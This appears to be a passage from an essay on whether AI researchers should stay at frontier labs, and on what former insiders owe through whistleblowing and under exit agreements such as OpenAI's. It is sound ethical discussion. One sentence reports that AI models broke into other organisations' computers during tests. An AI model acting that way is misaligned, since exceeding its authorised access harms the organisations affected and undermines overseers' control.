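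Williams thought other considerations could sometimes outweigh integrity. In a companion story, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen of them if a visitor named Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim probably should. The people Jim can save are standing in front of him, while George can only slow one laboratory by an unknown amount.

Coxon described his own choice in similar terms, as one between trying to help and saying "I want no part in this". Refusing can seem self-indulgent, because if George's refusal leads to a deadlier weapon, its victims gain nothing from his integrity. Williams's argument therefore seems to weaken as the good that someone could do by taking part becomes larger and more certain.

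Jonathan Glover discussed a related excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans to eat. Each bandit takes one bowl, and the villagers go hungry. The bandits feel guilty, so next time each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim he harmed nobody, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a share of a harm counts as a harm even when nobody can perceive that share.

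One employee's contribution to a risk can carry a large expected harm even in a large company, where it is tempting to excuse it as negligible. Suppose that Anthropic's work adds one percentage point to the chance of human extinction, and that its roughly 5,300 employees contribute equally. Each of them adds less than 0.0002 percentage points, which for a population of eight billion comes to about 15,000 expected deaths.

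The bean example is a reply to someone who says her part is too small to matter, but not to someone who says another bandit would have taken her place, because then the villagers would lose the same number of beans without her. Glover accepted that this second claim can be true but warned that people who make it tend to overlook side effects. For instance, a refusal may encourage a colleague to refuse, and accepting one doubtful job may make the next easier to accept.

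### What would a successor do?

Whether replaceability favours staying depends on which parts of a researcher's work someone else would do. Suppose that her safety work cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 0.010 percentage points, while her other contributions, such as making the model more capable, add 0.005. If she leaves, the company hires a successor who supplies a share *s* of the safety work and a share *h* of the harmful part. By staying, she adds only what the successor would not have supplied:

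net benefit of staying = (1 − *s*) × 0.010 − (1 − *h*) × 0.005

| Successor's share of the safety work | Successor's share of the harmful part | Safety lost if she leaves | Harm avoided if she leaves | Net effect of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.002 | 0.001 | benefit of 0.001 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.002 | 0.004 | harm of 0.002 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.008 | 0.001 | benefit of 0.007 |

In the top row, the successor is as good as the researcher at everything. Replaceability then reduces the benefit and the harm of her staying by the same proportion, so it can make a harmful job less harmful but cannot turn a harmful job into a good one, or the reverse. She therefore cannot justify staying by saying that someone else would do the job, unless she adds that they would do it differently.

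The middle row might describe a brilliant engineer who also does some competent safety work. Many people could take over the safety work, but few could match her improvements to the model, so if she leaves, the company mainly loses her harmful work. If her successor would do 80% of her safety work, staying helps only when that person would also cause more than 60% of the harm she does. The specialist in the bottom row has the best case for staying, because she does a rare kind of safety research and anyone on the team could do her routine engineering.

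Coxon did pretraining for most of his career. If such work has no safety benefit, staying is at best harmless, unless the successor would do more damage, as in George's case. If his rival would do 120% of the harm George does, George's presence cuts the risk by 0.001 points even though he does nothing good. But George knows how zealous his rival is because a colleague tells him, whereas a real researcher rarely knows who would succeed her and has an obvious motive for imagining someone reckless.

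The calculation also leaves out what else she could do and what her successor would otherwise be doing. If she could cut the risk by 0.003 points at an outside evaluator such as METR, she would do more good by leaving, since staying cuts it by only 0.001. But if the company replaces her with someone from a regulator where he was cutting the risk by 0.004 points, and nobody takes over his work there, her departure also eliminates that reduction, and staying is better again.

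One researcher's effects are too small to measure, and the benefits and harms of her work are hard to separate in practice. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably prevents accidents and also makes the model easier to sell. A safety researcher who counts only the prevented accidents will overstate the case for staying. Weighing benefits against harms is more useful for working out what she would have to believe to justify staying than for deciding whether to stay.

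### Steering from the inside

Another defence of staying is that insiders can change what the company does. Hirschman's point that the people who care most tend to leave first supports this defence, because their departure leaves fewer people to push for change from inside. In *evhub's Shortform*, a thread under his username, Hubinger wrote that one of his team's core responsibilities was finding places where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake, and he asked the public for suggestions. An outsider could make the same criticisms, but usually with less access to unreleased models and internal plans.

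There is some evidence that companies respond to their employees. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns. The companies also had more pressing reasons to pause, since their models had just broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI then told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

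Anthropic is the harder test, because it has had more safety-minded staff and leaders than its rivals from the beginning. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei lists sacrifices he says the company made, including delaying its Mythos model, strictly filtering biology questions and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were substantial. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Its careful employees did not prevent that, although they may have prevented something worse that outsiders never heard about.

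The claim "I can do more from inside" is too vague to check, but a researcher could ask which decision in the past year went differently because of her. She may have a good answer if she can delay a release until the company has dealt with her team's findings. If her memos get a polite reply and no action, she has no influence yet, though she might gain some later. She should also put the same question to a colleague who has no reason to flatter her, since the pressures that keep people on projects also make them overrate their influence.

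One drawback of staying is that respected safety researchers make a company look trustworthy, whether or not it takes their advice. In November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group that included the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, signed a statement criticising the gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct. The statement, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". An employee who shares that criticism can lend the company less credibility by saying so publicly, as Hubinger and Marks did, if her employer lets her.

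### "A rival would win"

In his radio interview, which WYSO published, Coxon said many who stay believe the race is inevitable and that they can only try to make it go safely. He compared the companies to characters in *The Lord of the Rings* who want to take the ring of power before somebody worse does. Each company thinks it can't stop the others, so it tries to get there first and more safely, and in doing so becomes one of the dangers it set out to prevent.

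The race argument can be sound. Suppose a careful company would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built superintelligence first, and a careless rival a 20% chance. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 15%. If the careful company drops out, the rival wins and the risk rises to 20%.

But the calculation assumes that the rival would behave the same way without competition. If it slowed down and did more testing, and its risk fell to 14%, the world would be safer with the careful company out of the race. The answer depends on how much of the danger comes from the race itself. Dropping out could relieve a lot of pressure if there is only one rival, but it might relieve hardly any if there are five, which would strengthen the case for staying in.

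The argument also depends on a real difference in safety between the companies. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, asks what anyone gains if Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, develops the system that kills everyone, and does so a little earlier. The question is fair, since Anthropic's own head of alignment science says the company has no plan for superintelligence. A company without a plan could still be safer, because it might be more likely to notice trouble and stop. But after several AI companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If the company must never fall behind, it can't stop for long either, and it loses much of the advantage of being careful.

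Coxon also thought that the companies had more choice than the argument implies. In the same radio interview, he said that they could show one another their safety cases, the detailed arguments that a system is safe enough, and agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they were satisfied. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. If the leaders on both sides want to slow down, their fear of each other is a reason to negotiate as well as to race. An agreement would still have to include companies that don't want one, or at least hold if they stay out.

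Soares, a longtime critic of the companies, says he is not sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than the competition. He is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances. Employees can check whether their company is acting on that responsibility. A company that sincerely regrets the race should support rules that would bind both itself and its rivals, and should be willing to give something up to get them.

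A good case for the company staying in the race does not necessarily apply to each of its employees. In the example above, suppose that one researcher's departure would lower the careful company's chance of winning from 50% to 49.99%. Because the rival is ten points more dangerous, the overall risk would rise by 0.001 percentage points. If her work also speeds up the race, and this adds more than 0.001 points of risk, she should leave even though the company should stay in.

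### Complicity

All these calculations are about what would happen if someone left. Many people feel they are also responsible for what they help to do, even if someone else would have done it in their place. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked in humanitarian aid, and the philosopher Robert Goodin tried to give this feeling some structure in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013).

One of their main cases is the camps that held Rwandan refugees after the genocide of 1994. Many of the people who had organised the killing controlled the camps and took a share of the food and medicine. Aid workers who stayed helped these organisers regain their strength, but leaving meant abandoning refugees who needed food and doctors. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew that year, while other sections stayed longer.

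For Lepora and Goodin, how complicit a person is depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly she contributes to it, how much her contribution matters, and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. Being replaceable does not clear her, because her contribution may be part of how the wrong came about even if someone else was ready to make it. Complicity counts against an action, but good enough reasons can outweigh it. An aid worker who fed killers to feed children may have been complicit and still have done the right thing.

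On this view, a pretraining researcher who believes the race is wrong is more complicit than a colleague who tests models for dangerous behaviour, because her work is more central to it. The tester may oppose the race, but she still helps the company release its models and lends it her reputation. If their shares would make them rich should the company win, both also have some interest in its winning, whatever they think of the race.

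The account gives no way to weigh these factors against each other, so two honest people could judge the same job differently. It also assumes that somebody is doing wrong. LeCun, who does not fear human extinction from AI, would say that a safety researcher at Anthropic is at worst complicit in an expensive mistake.

Whether it is right to stay on a project that is merely hopeless depends partly on whether the people paying for it are being deceived. If investors know that a method has a 5% chance of working and choose to fund it, a researcher who thinks the true figure is 2% wrongs nobody by taking a salary, as long as she answers honestly when asked. But if her managers promise results that everyone in the laboratory knows are impossible, her work and reputation help them deceive the people who pay. Parnas made this complaint about colleagues who wanted missile-defence money for research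 they thought would never produce a missile defence.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepted a degree of complicity before he joined Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was leaving a large charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He wrote that he saw a double-digit chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic was not immune to the pressures of the race. His reasoning has the same structure as that of the aid workers who stayed, and it is open to the same reply, that someone can sincerely acknowledge a moral compromise every year and still continue it for too long.

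### Deciding in advance when to leave

An advantage of staying is that a researcher can usually resign later, whereas a company may not take back someone who has denounced it. But this option is valuable only if she would use it, and the pressures to stay tend to grow. That is a reason to decide early what would make her leave, as Summers and Markusen suggested.

Rotblat had such a condition, the threat of a German bomb, and he left the Manhattan Project when that threat ended. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason, but by then they had found new reasons to continue.

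A researcher who stays can base her conditions for leaving on her reasons for staying, since each reason can stop being true. If she stays to steer the project, she might leave if the company releases a model over her team's written objection without answering it. If she relies on the race argument, she could leave if her employer lobbies against a rule that would slow its rivals as much as itself. If she stays because a successor would do less for safety, she could leave once more than a set share of her time goes into making models more capable. A vague condition such as "if things get bad" is of little use because things usually get worse gradually.

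Even a researcher who sets precise conditions for staying can miss gradual change. Suppose a company weakens its safety rules five times, by 4% each time. No single revision looks like a reason to resign, but together they remove about 18% of the original protection. She should therefore compare the current rules with those in force when she joined, and keep a copy of the original rules if her confidentiality agreement allows it.

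She also has to be able to afford to leave. Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would try to arrange his lifestyle and commitments so that he would be "very financially comfortable" with leaving, or with Anthropic's shares losing their value. He admitted that the shares might still distort his judgement. A reader asked why he would take them at all, when his work might one day lead him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe, and saying so could cost him a fortune. Carlsmith planned to accept them for the time being. The reader's argument is stronger, at least for people whose job is to judge whether a model is safe, because they act as auditors, and few employers would let an auditor hold shares in the company she audits.

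Fixed conditions can also lead a researcher to resign at the wrong time. A company might break one of them in the middle of an emergency, when she is the person best able to limit the damage. Instead of resigning automatically, she could plan to leave within a month unless she can persuade a friend outside the company that she should stay. The friend needs to know what she promised herself, and should preferably own no shares in the company.

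Colleagues can make such commitments together. A company can replace one safety researcher, perhaps with someone who does 80% of her work, but it could hardly replace fifty in the same week. If fifty people agree to resign only if all the others do, none risks leaving alone, and managers have a reason to listen before anyone resigns. The agreement would be most useful if managers knew about it, but they could then break it up by promoting some members or dismissing the organiser.

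## What does a researcher owe after leaving?

A researcher who resigns still knows things about the project that its funders, its customers and the public may not. Whether she must tell them is a question in the ethics of whistleblowing, but philosophers have mainly considered people who still have the job. They disagree about why someone would have a duty to disclose, and only some of the reasons they propose still apply after she resigns.

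### Preventing serious harm

The philosopher Richard De George set out the best-known test for when engineers should go public about a product's safety in an essay on the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn when another car hit it from behind. *DeGeorge's Conditions* (Lee, 2006) reproduces the wording. De George thought engineers may go public if the product will do "serious and considerable" harm, they have told their superiors, and they have then tried every channel inside the company, including the board of directors. They have a duty to do so only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that publicity "will in fact prevent the threatened serious harm".

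A later version weakens the requirement that publicity will work. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, teaching material on skipped tests of military electronics at Hughes Aircraft, gives De George's 1990 test, which requires only "a reasonable chance of success". Suppose a researcher thinks a public warning has a 40% chance of stopping a launch that could kill hundreds of people. She has no duty to give the warning under the original wording, but probably does under the later one. The later wording seems better, because someone who sees a house on fire should call the fire brigade even if it will probably arrive too late.

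The demand to try every internal channel can also be too strict, for instance when the product ships on Friday and the board doesn't meet for a month. The longer version in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* allows for this by requiring a whistleblower to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety.

Other writers hold that an engineer has a duty to blow the whistle whenever it is permissible. Bouville (2008), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, quotes this view from an engineering-ethics textbook. It could require an engineer to sacrifice her career for a warning that nobody would heed. De George's extra conditions rule out such a requirement.

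The philosopher Michael Davis made the main objection to De George in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). He argued that the standard theory does not fit what people know about whistleblowers. It treats speaking out as a modest duty to prevent harm, but whistleblowers often suffer badly for it. Many expose frauds that endanger nobody's life, and many fail to prevent the harm they warn about. Davis's main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rocket manufacturer Morton Thiokol, who had argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Boisjoly made his disclosures to a presidential commission after the shuttle had broken apart and its crew of seven had died.

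Defenders of De George reply that Davis misunderstood the theory and misread his examples. The conditions state when people must speak, so they still allow whistleblowers to do more than they have to. Boisjoly's testimony could also protect the next crew, and NASA redesigned the faulty joint before it flew another shuttle in 1988. This reply is a good one for Challenger but works less well for fraud, because De George's rule covers information about the safety of a product, and a company can cheat its investors with a product that endangers nobody.

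### Avoiding complicity

Davis based the duty on a person's own part in the wrong. In a passage quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, he suggested that it derives "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". On his theory, a person must tell the public, or someone suitable who represents it, what she knows when all of these conditions hold:

- What she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation.
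- She is a voluntary member of that organisation.
- She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
- She believes that her work will contribute to the wrong, more or less directly, if she does not reveal what she knows.
- She has good grounds for both beliefs.
- Both beliefs are true.

Davis's condition about work excludes an outsider who finds a document in a bin, and his condition about membership excludes people forced to work for the organisation. He limited the duty to legitimate organisations, which leaves out criminal gangs, whose members should not have joined in the first place. The beliefs must also be true, so someone who had good evidence but was wrong had no duty to speak, though she has an excuse if she did. Davis did not require the disclosure to succeed or the person to complain internally, although an internal complaint that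 made managers stop would end the duty.

Boisjoly's testimony fits this theory well. The evening before the launch, he had stopped objecting once his superiors made clear they would no longer listen. He later helped prepare those superiors to testify about the joint. Davis thought Thiokol was trying to mislead the government about the accident. It would have used Boisjoly's earlier silence and the knowledge he had given his superiors to do so, and he had to speak to keep his own work out of a cover-up.

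The obvious objection is that Davis's theory gives no duty to people whose work has nothing to do with the wrong. If an accountant at a car company learns by chance that the brakes will fail, her bookkeeping doesn't contribute to the fault, so the theory doesn't require her to make a phone call that could save lives. Davis can reply that he didn't claim to describe the only source of the duty to speak, and that the accountant may still have the ordinary duty to prevent serious harm when she easily can. This is a fair reply, but it means his theory adds to De George's and cannot replace it.

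Complicity is also harder to end than the theory suggests. If a researcher denounces a company but it keeps using her code, her work contributes to the wrong as much as before. She no longer helps to hide the wrong, which matters, but she is still one of the people who made it possible.

### Loyalty, accusation and the duties of a job

In *The Morality of Whistle-Blowing*, the philosopher Sissela Bok considers the conflict between professionals' loyalties and their obligation to protect the public. She identifies three elements in whistleblowing. It is dissent, so the whistleblower has to get her facts right and be sure that they concern the public. It is a breach of loyalty to colleagues and the organisation, so she should first look for a less damaging way to put things right. It also accuses particular people, and she owes them fairness.

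Bok thought that warning of an avalanche would not be whistleblowing, because nobody is to blame for it. She also thought that past misdeeds justify an alarm only if they still affect what an organisation does, and that risks far in the future are too remote to support accusations against individuals. Much of what worries AI researchers is similarly remote. Someone who fears a system not yet built is free to dissent, but she has little basis for accusing anyone unless people are doing something wrong now, such as hiding test results.

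Many people would deny that an employee owes loyalty to a company that would dismiss her whenever it suited. Oxford University Press notes that some scholars question whether whistleblowing is disloyal, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) raises the question of why anyone might consider it wrong. Bok's point holds even if a researcher owes the company no loyalty. She still has obligations after she leaves, because she has usually promised to keep some things confidential and her colleagues have trusted her with half-formed ideas and private doubts.

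The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola argue in *Is whistleblowing a duty?* (2018) that whistleblowing is a duty when it is part of an organisation's own practice of public accountability, but that one person's act of dissent may deserve praise without being a duty. On this view, an engineer who reports that someone has deleted failed trials is doing a routine part of her job, much as she is when she signs off a test.

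Critics of this approach want to keep disclosure as a last resort. Santoro (2023), responding to a related account of the duties of office, also objects that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to counteract what goes wrong. A junior engineer may only be able to file a report, whereas a head of safety can delay a launch. The duty could vary with the job, so that filing the report would be enough for the junior engineer. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) also allow for exceptional acts of conscience alongside the everyday duty, and these cover cases where the organisation ignores the report.

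Researchers who leave a project still owe any report they should have made while they worked on it. Bocchiola and Ceva (2021), in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, entrust the oversight of institutions primarily to their members, and someone who has resigned is no longer a member. But an engineer who should have reported the deleted trials in March, and resigned in April without doing so, still owes the report. Otherwise people could escape this duty by leaving.

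### What resignation changes

A researcher who resigns loses most internal channels, such as writing to her manager or raising the matter in a meeting. If she tried them before she left, she has already met De George's requirement. If she left without raising her concerns, she can still write to the board or the head of safety. Usually she should do that before she talks to a newspaper, because they may be able to fix the problem and haven't yet had the chance.

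Her knowledge also goes out of date. Suppose a system has a dangerous fault when she leaves, and each new release has a 30% chance of removing it. After three releases, the chance that the fault is still there is 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 34%. If she then warns that the system has this fault, she will probably be wrong, even though the fault was there when she left. She can avoid this mistake by saying when she saw the fault and asking what the company has changed since.

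Finally, she stops contributing new work. Davis seems to have thought that this ended any duty to blow the whistle. He required the whistleblower to be a voluntary member of the organisation, and according to CIO Wiki's summary of his 2003 essay, he held that nobody can blow the whistle on a firm after leaving it. Near and Miceli's broader definition includes former members, as does the one quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*.

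Davis's view has some merit, since an employee who stays silent keeps contributing her skills to the wrong after a former employee has stopped. But it has odd results, such as excluding Erika Cheung, who left the laboratory of the blood-testing company Theranos in 2014 because she didn't trust its results. She wrote to a federal regulator in September 2015, well over a year after leaving, and inspectors soon found that the laboratory was putting patients in danger. Her information was old but still accurate enough to be useful.

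The restriction also fails to account for how long software stays in use. A model may run for years after the researcher who trained it leaves, and if her work contributes to a wrong, resigning does not reduce that contribution. Requiring that she was a voluntary member when she did the work would fit Davis's own reasoning better. Her duty under the complicity theory would then weaken as her successors replaced what she had built, and end once none of it was in use.

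People who have contributed to a continuing problem can often do something about it without going to the press. *Obligatory Whistleblowing*, Boot's work on government wrongdoing, discusses what he calls "obligations of remedy". Someone who neglects such an obligation deserves blame, though other moral reasons can outweigh it. Whistleblowing may be the most effective way to fulfil the obligation, but Boot permits it only under conditions that include serving the public interest and minimising harm. By the same reasoning, a former AI researcher might do enough by explaining an old design to an auditor or telling the engineer who inherited it where it fails.

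Loui and Miller (2007), in *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing*, give the example of a team that makes mistakes in a complicated analysis of network traffic. The team must correct the analysis and tell the readers of its first report. This duty continues after a researcher changes jobs, because readers may still rely on the false result. A researcher who published a benchmark score and later learns that the test questions were in the training data should say so, even if she now works elsewhere.

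### One engineer, three versions of a project

Nadia, a hypothetical engineer, spends three years at a company building an AI system to run electricity grids. She writes the part that predicts which equipment is about to fail. She finds that its predictions are no better than chance in extreme weather, when they matter most. She tells her manager, the head of research and the board. They disagree with her, and she resigns without taking any documents.

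In the first version, the system never leaves the laboratory, and the only loss is $200 million of investors' money. Nadia's objection fails De George's test because nobody faces serious harm from a product that isn't used. Pure feasibility objections typically fail for this reason, since systems that don't work are often never released. The test allows her to say publicly that she thinks the method cannot work, but it gives her no duty to say so and no justification for revealing secrets to prove it.

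Davis's test depends on what the investors know. If the company has told them about the failures in extreme weather, they are making a legitimate bet and nobody is doing anything wrong. But suppose it shows them a demonstration built from Nadia's code, with every storm removed from the test data, and tells them the method works in all conditions. That is serious wrongdoing even if no one is injured, and her work is part of it. If a former member can have the duty, she ought to tell the investors or an authority that protects them.

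The same facts can support either a feasibility objection or an accusation of fraud, depending on what managers knew and what they told the people paying. Nira Schwartz accused the contractor TRW of fraud, alleging that it knew its missile-defence software performed far worse than it told the government. Bowyer quotes a Pentagon criminal investigator who accused the company of "knowingly covering up its failure". The reviewers judged the software more favourably, which gave TRW some support. In 2022, a jury convicted Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients.

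In the second version, power companies have bought Nadia's system and cut back their inspections. Inspectors used to find 80 of every 100 transformers that were about to fail. The system finds 50, so 30 more fail, and some of those failures start fires. The harm is serious and she has taken her concerns as far as the board, so De George would allow her to go public. She left her documents behind, as she should have, but the TU Delft wording also accepts evidence that is accessible to the whistleblower. A power company can check her claim by comparing the system's predictions with its own repair records. A warning is therefore likely to work, and she probably has a duty to give one. It makes sense for her to start with the power companies or their safety regulator, who can act without a newspaper story.

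Davis would probably agree, on the extended version of his theory, if the company knows that the predictions fail and keeps selling them. His position is less clear if her managers honestly believe that she has misread the data. They may be careless, and carelessness about other people's safety can be a serious wrong, but she would need to show that they had ignored good evidence. De George's test is easier to meet in this case, because people can be in danger even if nobody has behaved badly.

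In the third version, the company is about to let the system control switching across an entire country's grid. Nadia thinks there is a 5% chance that the system will cause a week-long winter blackout that kills 2,000 people, an expected loss of 100 lives. De George's original wording concerns harm that a product "will" do, but this harm probably won't happen. The 1990 version refers to a substantial threat, which fits better, since people wouldn't accept a 5% chance of such a disaster from a dam.

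In this version, Nadia's difficulty is proving the danger. An impartial observer could confirm that the predictions fail in storms and still put the risk of a national blackout at one in a thousand. To meet Davis's conditions, she has to show that exposing millions of people to such a risk without their agreement is seriously wrong, and that her estimate of the risk is roughly right. She doesn't have to show that the blackout will happen. She has a strong case for taking her findings to the grid regulator, which can test the system in private and block it. Researchers who fear a disaster from frontier AI have a harder choice, because there may be no regulator with comparable powers, and a public warning may be all they can offer.

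### What the professional codes require

The professional codes would give Nadia more definite instructions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society approved the Software Engineering Code of Ethics in 1999. Bowyer quotes the clause that best fits the first version of her case. Software engineers are to "identify, document, collect evidence and report to the client or the employer promptly" if they think a project is likely to fail or prove too expensive.

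This clause covers an objection that a project is infeasible, even if the project involves no danger or deception. It requires only that the client or employer hear about the problem, which Nadia arranged when she went to the board. A researcher who left without telling anyone can still send the memo late. If a company hides bad news from its client, an engineer who tells the client satisfies the clause. Parnas wrote his letter of resignation long before this code existed, but he sent it to the office that had hired the panel.

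Under other clauses, engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and meets its specifications, and should disclose any danger they reasonably believe it poses to "appropriate persons or authorities". *The Public Is the Priority* (Gotterbarn and Miller, 2009) works through an invented case. A company sells radar that sees through walls, and is secretly developing a device that makes such radar show people several metres from where they are. An engineer fears that someone will fire at the wrong place. Under the code, she should first raise this with the people involved, unless that is impossible, counterproductive or dangerous. If the company insists on endangering the public, she should go outside it. Gotterbarn and Miller call this decision straightforward, but admit that the personal consequences might be catastrophic.

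The ACM's code of ethics, revised in 2018, tells computing professionals to report signs of risk that might lead to harm, and says that they may have to "blow the whistle" if leaders do nothing. It adds that capricious or misguided reports can also do harm. A passage on machine learning, which bears directly on Nadia's third version, says that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess those risks often or not deploy it.

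Under the 2018 code, members should also protect confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself, and even then they should give it only to appropriate authorities. According to Bowyer, members of the Association of Information Technology Professionals promise never to "withhold information that is germane to a problem or situation of public concern". Taken literally, that promise would oblige Nadia to publish everything in all three versions, and no employer could trust a professional who kept it.

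The codes are weakly enforced. Loui and Miller pointed out in 2007 that computing professionals in the United States could not be licensed, apart from software engineers in Texas. An AI researcher can ignore the ACM's code and keep working, whereas a doctor who ignores her profession's rules can lose the right to practise. The codes are still useful as a public record of what experienced engineers expect of one another. Unlike Davis's theory, they also apply to someone who has left a company, because that person usually stays in the profession.

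### Speaking as a former insider

Because a former researcher worked on the project, people will give extra weight to whatever she discloses. That gives her some duties that an outside critic has to a lesser degree or not at all, regardless of what her contract and the law allow her to say.

A researcher should be candid about why she left, but she doesn't owe everyone an explanation. If she resigned because of illness or a quarrel, she can keep that private. But when she presents her departure as evidence about the project, she should mention the other reasons that mattered. An engineer who was passed over for promotion in May and resigned over safety in June may be right about safety. If she leaves out the promotion, her former employer will probably bring it up, and people may doubt the rest of what she said.

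She also has to be accurate about what she doesn't know. Loui and Miller ask software developers to be as open as possible about known faults and the likelihood of others, and a critic should be just as careful about the limits of her evidence. Nadia could say that when she left in June the predictions failed in storms, that she had not seen the system's other parts, and that she put the risk of a national blackout at about 5%. This is less exciting than "this system will black out the country", but engineers could check it and the company would have to answer it. If later evidence showed she was wrong, she should say so as publicly as she gave the warning.

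Researchers who criticize a project after leaving should disclose financial interests that discourage their criticism as well as those that encourage it. Under the ACM code, members should be open about anything that might create a real or apparent conflict of interest. Readers readily suspect a critic who has joined a competitor, and LeCun's readers have reason to. They are less likely to notice that a critic who still holds shares in her former employer has a reason to delay or soften her warning.

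Disclosure doesn't remove the bias. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with advice from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. It is better for a former researcher to give evidence that others can check and, if she can afford it, to sell or give away her shares, as Coxon pledged to do with his equity.

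Some details are too dangerous to publish even when the general warning is justified. Nadia can say that false sensor readings could make the system shut down a substation without publishing those readings. Someone who knows that a chatbot will help with biological weapons can say so without revealing the prompts. Security researchers, who have long faced this problem, commonly report a flaw to the software's maker first and wait a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing. A former AI researcher could do the same, or give the details to a regulator. But a company shouldn't be able to use the danger of the details to suppress the fact that a problem exists.

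The colleagues a researcher leaves behind are the easiest people for her to treat unfairly, because they usually can't answer her. Some of them may share her doubts and be arguing inside the company. The Software Engineering Code requires engineers to give colleagues' opinions and concerns a fair hearing, and forbids managers to punish anyone for raising ethical concerns. A researcher who has left should give her former colleagues the same fair hearing. She can criticise a decision without calling everyone who worked on it a coward, and she should name individuals only if they were responsible for it and she has evidence against them. She also has to be careful with what people told her in private. If she was on a team of four and says that "a colleague on my team agreed with me", the company has only three people to question.

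## What can a contract stop a former researcher from saying?

Nadia, the hypothetical engineer from the power-grid project, may have a duty to warn the public but have signed a promise not to. Researchers usually sign a confidentiality agreement when they join an AI company. Some also promise, when they join or leave, never to criticise the company. These promises overlap, but each forbids some statements that the other allows.

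Nadia would break a confidentiality agreement by revealing how her predictions did in 80 storm tests, whether they failed 40 or passed them all, because the results are secret even if they make the company look good. She could break a non-disparagement clause by saying that she didn't believe the company's public safety report, or even by repeating a true and damaging newspaper story.

The duty to keep a particular fact secret normally ends once the fact is public, unless the person who promised secrecy leaked it. The duty can end quickly in AI, where companies often publish or abandon methods within a few years. But a ban on criticism lasts as long as the contract says, which may be for life, even if the facts become public.

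If a former researcher breaks a contract by leaking a secret or criticizing the company, the employer can ask a court to order them to stop and to award compensation. Compensation for a leaked secret can be enormous, because a rival that learns a training method may save years of work. The loss from a critical interview is much harder to measure, so some employers state in the contract what the researcher would have to give up, such as severance pay or, in OpenAI's former exit agreements, vested equity worth far more.

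### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It barred them from ever criticising the company, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to a passage of her report that the blogger Willison quotes. People who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

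OpenAI was threatening to take what people had already earned. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) calls such a provision fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley. Employees technically held units that entitled them to part of the company's profits, but these served the same purpose as shares.

OpenAI told departing employees to sign a release of claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units, according to a separation letter that the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox. Employers commonly ask for a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's version also contained the lifetime ban on criticism. Some people had only seven days to sign, and OpenAI pushed back when at least two of them asked for more time, according to Business Insider's summary of Vox's reporting. That left them very little time to find a lawyer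 and make a decision involving millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, focusing on forecasting. In 2023 he urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety". According to Kokotajlo's account in Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, Altman claimed to agree but very little changed. Kokotajlo announced his resignation in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would build artificial general intelligence responsibly, and he refused to sign the exit agreement.

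The most detailed account of what followed is *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. On 11 May Kokotajlo confirmed on LessWrong, an online forum, that he had not signed and that the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. On the lower estimate, losing it would have left the family with about $300,000. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him.

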